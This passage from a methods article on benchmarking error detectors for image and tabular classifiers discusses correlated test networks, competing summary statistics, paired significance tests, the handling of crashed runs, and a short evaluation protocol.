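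Balancing the detector's training data repeats existing errors or discards correct outputs, so it adds no new errors. Developers can collect more errors by using images that the classifier hasn't trained on. For example, they can split 40,000 training images into five parts, train five copies of the network on four parts each, and record each copy's mistakes on the part it hasn't seen. At 80% accuracy, this would give the detector about 8,000 errors to learn from. The drawbacks are that it takes five extra training runs and the errors come from slightly different networks.

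### Twenty-nine models, four datasets

Both the DeepInfer study and the re-run by Pinconschi and colleagues used 29 tabular networks, but these networks share only four datasets, and 21 of them use either Bank Customer or German Credit. Each of the nine German Credit networks made 2 errors in the original evaluation and 33 in the re-run. These equal totals make it plausible, though not certain, that the networks failed on the same loan applicants. If they did, the 297 German Credit errors in the re-run concern only 33 people.

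A simple formula shows how much such overlap matters. If m results have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Nine networks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. Adding a tenth network on the same applicants would hardly help, while a new dataset could help a great deal.

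Guo's study shows that a formula that works well on many new networks can still be much less accurate on new images. He fitted a formula that predicts what share of the images that classifiers fail on are mislabeled. In 394 tests on ImageNet, using 36 networks that he hadn't used to fit it, the predictions were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points. In three tests on ImageNet-V2, a collection of new images gathered in the same way as the originals, the average error was 10.3 points.

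The same caution applies to the 385 test cells in Shin and Kim's evaluation of CANARY, because 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet validation images. Only the other 10 cover natural changes, using ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. These 10 make up less than 3% of the average, so a detector could fail badly on both datasets and still have a good average score.

### Averages, ranks, wins and worst cases

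Even when the individual scores are fixed, there are several ways to combine them. The published MCC scores from the re-run are a useful illustration. Those scores were faulty, so the table shows only how the summaries behave:

| Summary over the tabular networks | DeepInfer | SelfChecker | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 29 networks | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average of the four dataset averages | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
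| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.66 | 2.14 | 2.21 |
| Networks on which it scored highest | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Datasets on which it had the highest average | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest score | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

DeepInfer leads by 0.08 if every network counts equally, but by only 0.03 if every dataset counts equally, because Bank Customer contributes 12 of the 29 networks. SelfChecker has a higher average than Prophecy, although Prophecy beats it on 16 of the 29 networks. SelfChecker also has the worst single result.

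Averaging scores across datasets suits a user who expects a similar mix of tasks and cares how large the differences are. The scores must be comparable across datasets, though, and F1 scores are not when error rates differ. Ranking the detectors avoids that problem, but a lead of 0.001 then counts the same as a lead of 0.5. On the network GC5, for example, SelfChecker came first with 0.343 against DeepInfer's 0.342.

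Counting first places can be the most misleading method, because the result depends on which other detectors are compared. In the 385 cells, fDBD had the best AUROC 15 times and Doctor, a score computed from the class probabilities, only four times. Yet Doctor matched or beat MSP in 59 cells, while fDBD did so in 40. Doctor's largest drop below MSP was 0.032, about half of fDBD's 0.066, and its average was higher on ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4. Doctor rarely ranks first because it behaves much like MSP, but a user who can't test a detector on new data first would be safer with it than with fDBD.

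The worst case is the most relevant summary for such a user. It gets worse as a benchmark grows, because more tests give a detector more chances to fail, so worst cases are comparable only when every detector is run on the same tests. A very bad result on a small test set may also be mostly due to chance.

### Could the difference be chance?

A comparison of two detectors should account for the fact that both were tested on the same errors. On the 64 MNIST errors, SelfChecker caught one more than Dissector. If SelfChecker caught 3 that Dissector missed, and Dissector caught 2 that SelfChecker missed, the difference in recall is 1.6 points with a margin of error of about 7. If those counts were 13 and 12, the difference would be the same but the margin would be about 15. The published totals fit both cases, so readers can't calculate the margin without both detectors' results for each image.

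With those verdicts, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap, which works for any score:

1. Draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate both detectors' scores on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Each resample has to use the same images for both detectors. If several networks labelled the same images, the resample should include every network's results for each image drawn, so that the interval reflects the overlap between networks. Guo resampled images this way when he compared accuracy under the original and corrected labels.

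The interval accounts for chance differences between images from the same source, but not for differences between datasets. Judging how the results would carry over to another dataset means counting each dataset as one observation, which leaves much less evidence. After correcting the swapped columns in the re-run, Prophecy's MCC is higher than DeepInfer's on 28 of the 29 tabular networks. If these were independent tests of two equally good detectors, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about one in nine million. But the networks cover only four datasets. Prophecy has the higher average on all four, and the chance that one of two equally good detectors would win on all four is 2 / 2⁴, or one in eight. Under this test, called the sign test, a detector that wins on every dataset needs at least six of them to reach the usual 5% level.

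Prophecy's lead over DeepInfer is still believable, because the gap is large and DeepInfer did no better than chance on thousands of outputs. But the four datasets can't establish how often Prophecy would beat DeepInfer on other tabular data.

Evaluators often compare three or more detectors with the Friedman test, which ranks the detectors on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. On the published MCC scores in the table above, the test gives a p-value of 0.07 when all 29 networks count as independent, and about 0.43 when each of the four dataset averages counts as one observation. DeepInfer's reported first place on the tabular data was therefore weakly supported, even setting aside the faulty columns.

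Large benchmarks also produce some false differences because they involve many comparisons. If 20 detectors were equally good and evaluators tested all 190 pairs at the 5% level, they would expect nine or ten significant results. They can avoid most of these by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as each new detector against MSP, or by using a stricter threshold for each test.

### What to do with runs that fail

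Averages can also depend on results that don't exist. In DeepInfer's comparison, SelfChecker crashed on five networks and raised no alarms on 15 others. Ahmed and colleagues reported an average recall of 0.59 and F1 of 0.52 for it on high-accuracy models, but their table allows several other averages:

| How to treat failed runs | Networks | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out crashes and silent runs | 9 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
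| Leave out crashes, count silent runs as 0 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Count both as 0 | 29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the nine networks where SelfChecker raised alarms, DeepInfer's averages were 0.86 and 0.79, slightly below SelfChecker's. Across all 29 networks, DeepInfer's averages were much higher than SelfChecker's. Neither comparison is fair, because the two tools' figures seem to use different positive classes, but the difference between the two results shows how much a comparison can depend on how failures are treated.

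Leaving out failures shows how well a detector works on the networks it supports, which is useful to a developer who has one of those networks. It can also overrate a fragile tool, which might crash on exactly the networks where it would have performed worst. Counting failures as 0 comes closer to measuring the tool's general usefulness, but the score then depends on software quality as well as detection.

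A fair report gives the number of crashes and silent runs, then compares all detectors on the networks where every one of them ran. If evaluators also want a single overall figure, they can treat a crash as a system without a detector, which catches no errors and raises no false alarms, so that the expected cost has a clear meaning. They should also explain silent runs, because a recall of 0 is a valid result for a detector that works correctly and finds nothing suspicious, whereas a detector that can't read a network with a single output has failed to run. If evaluators modify a tool to make it run, as Pinconschi and colleagues did with SelfChecker and DeepInfer, they should report the modified version as a separate detector.

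### A short protocol

These steps would have prevented most of the problems above:

1. Choose the main score, the main comparison and the treatment of failed runs before seeing any results.
2. Give every detector the same trained networks, data splits and list of errors. Have people recheck the label of each error without seeing the alarms.
3. Let every detector use the same labelled data for tuning and try a similar number of settings. Set all thresholds by one rule, such as a false alarm rate of 5% on validation data.
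4. Include MSP, a detector that never raises an alarm, one that always does, and one that raises alarms at random.
5. Publish all four counts for every network and detector, along with each verdict, so that others can calculate paired differences.
6. Give an interval for recall and for each detector's difference from MSP. Show the results for each dataset before any average, and state how many datasets, networks and distinct errors the average covers.
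7. If the test has too few errors for the margin that users need, collect more errors or report that the detectors can't be separated.
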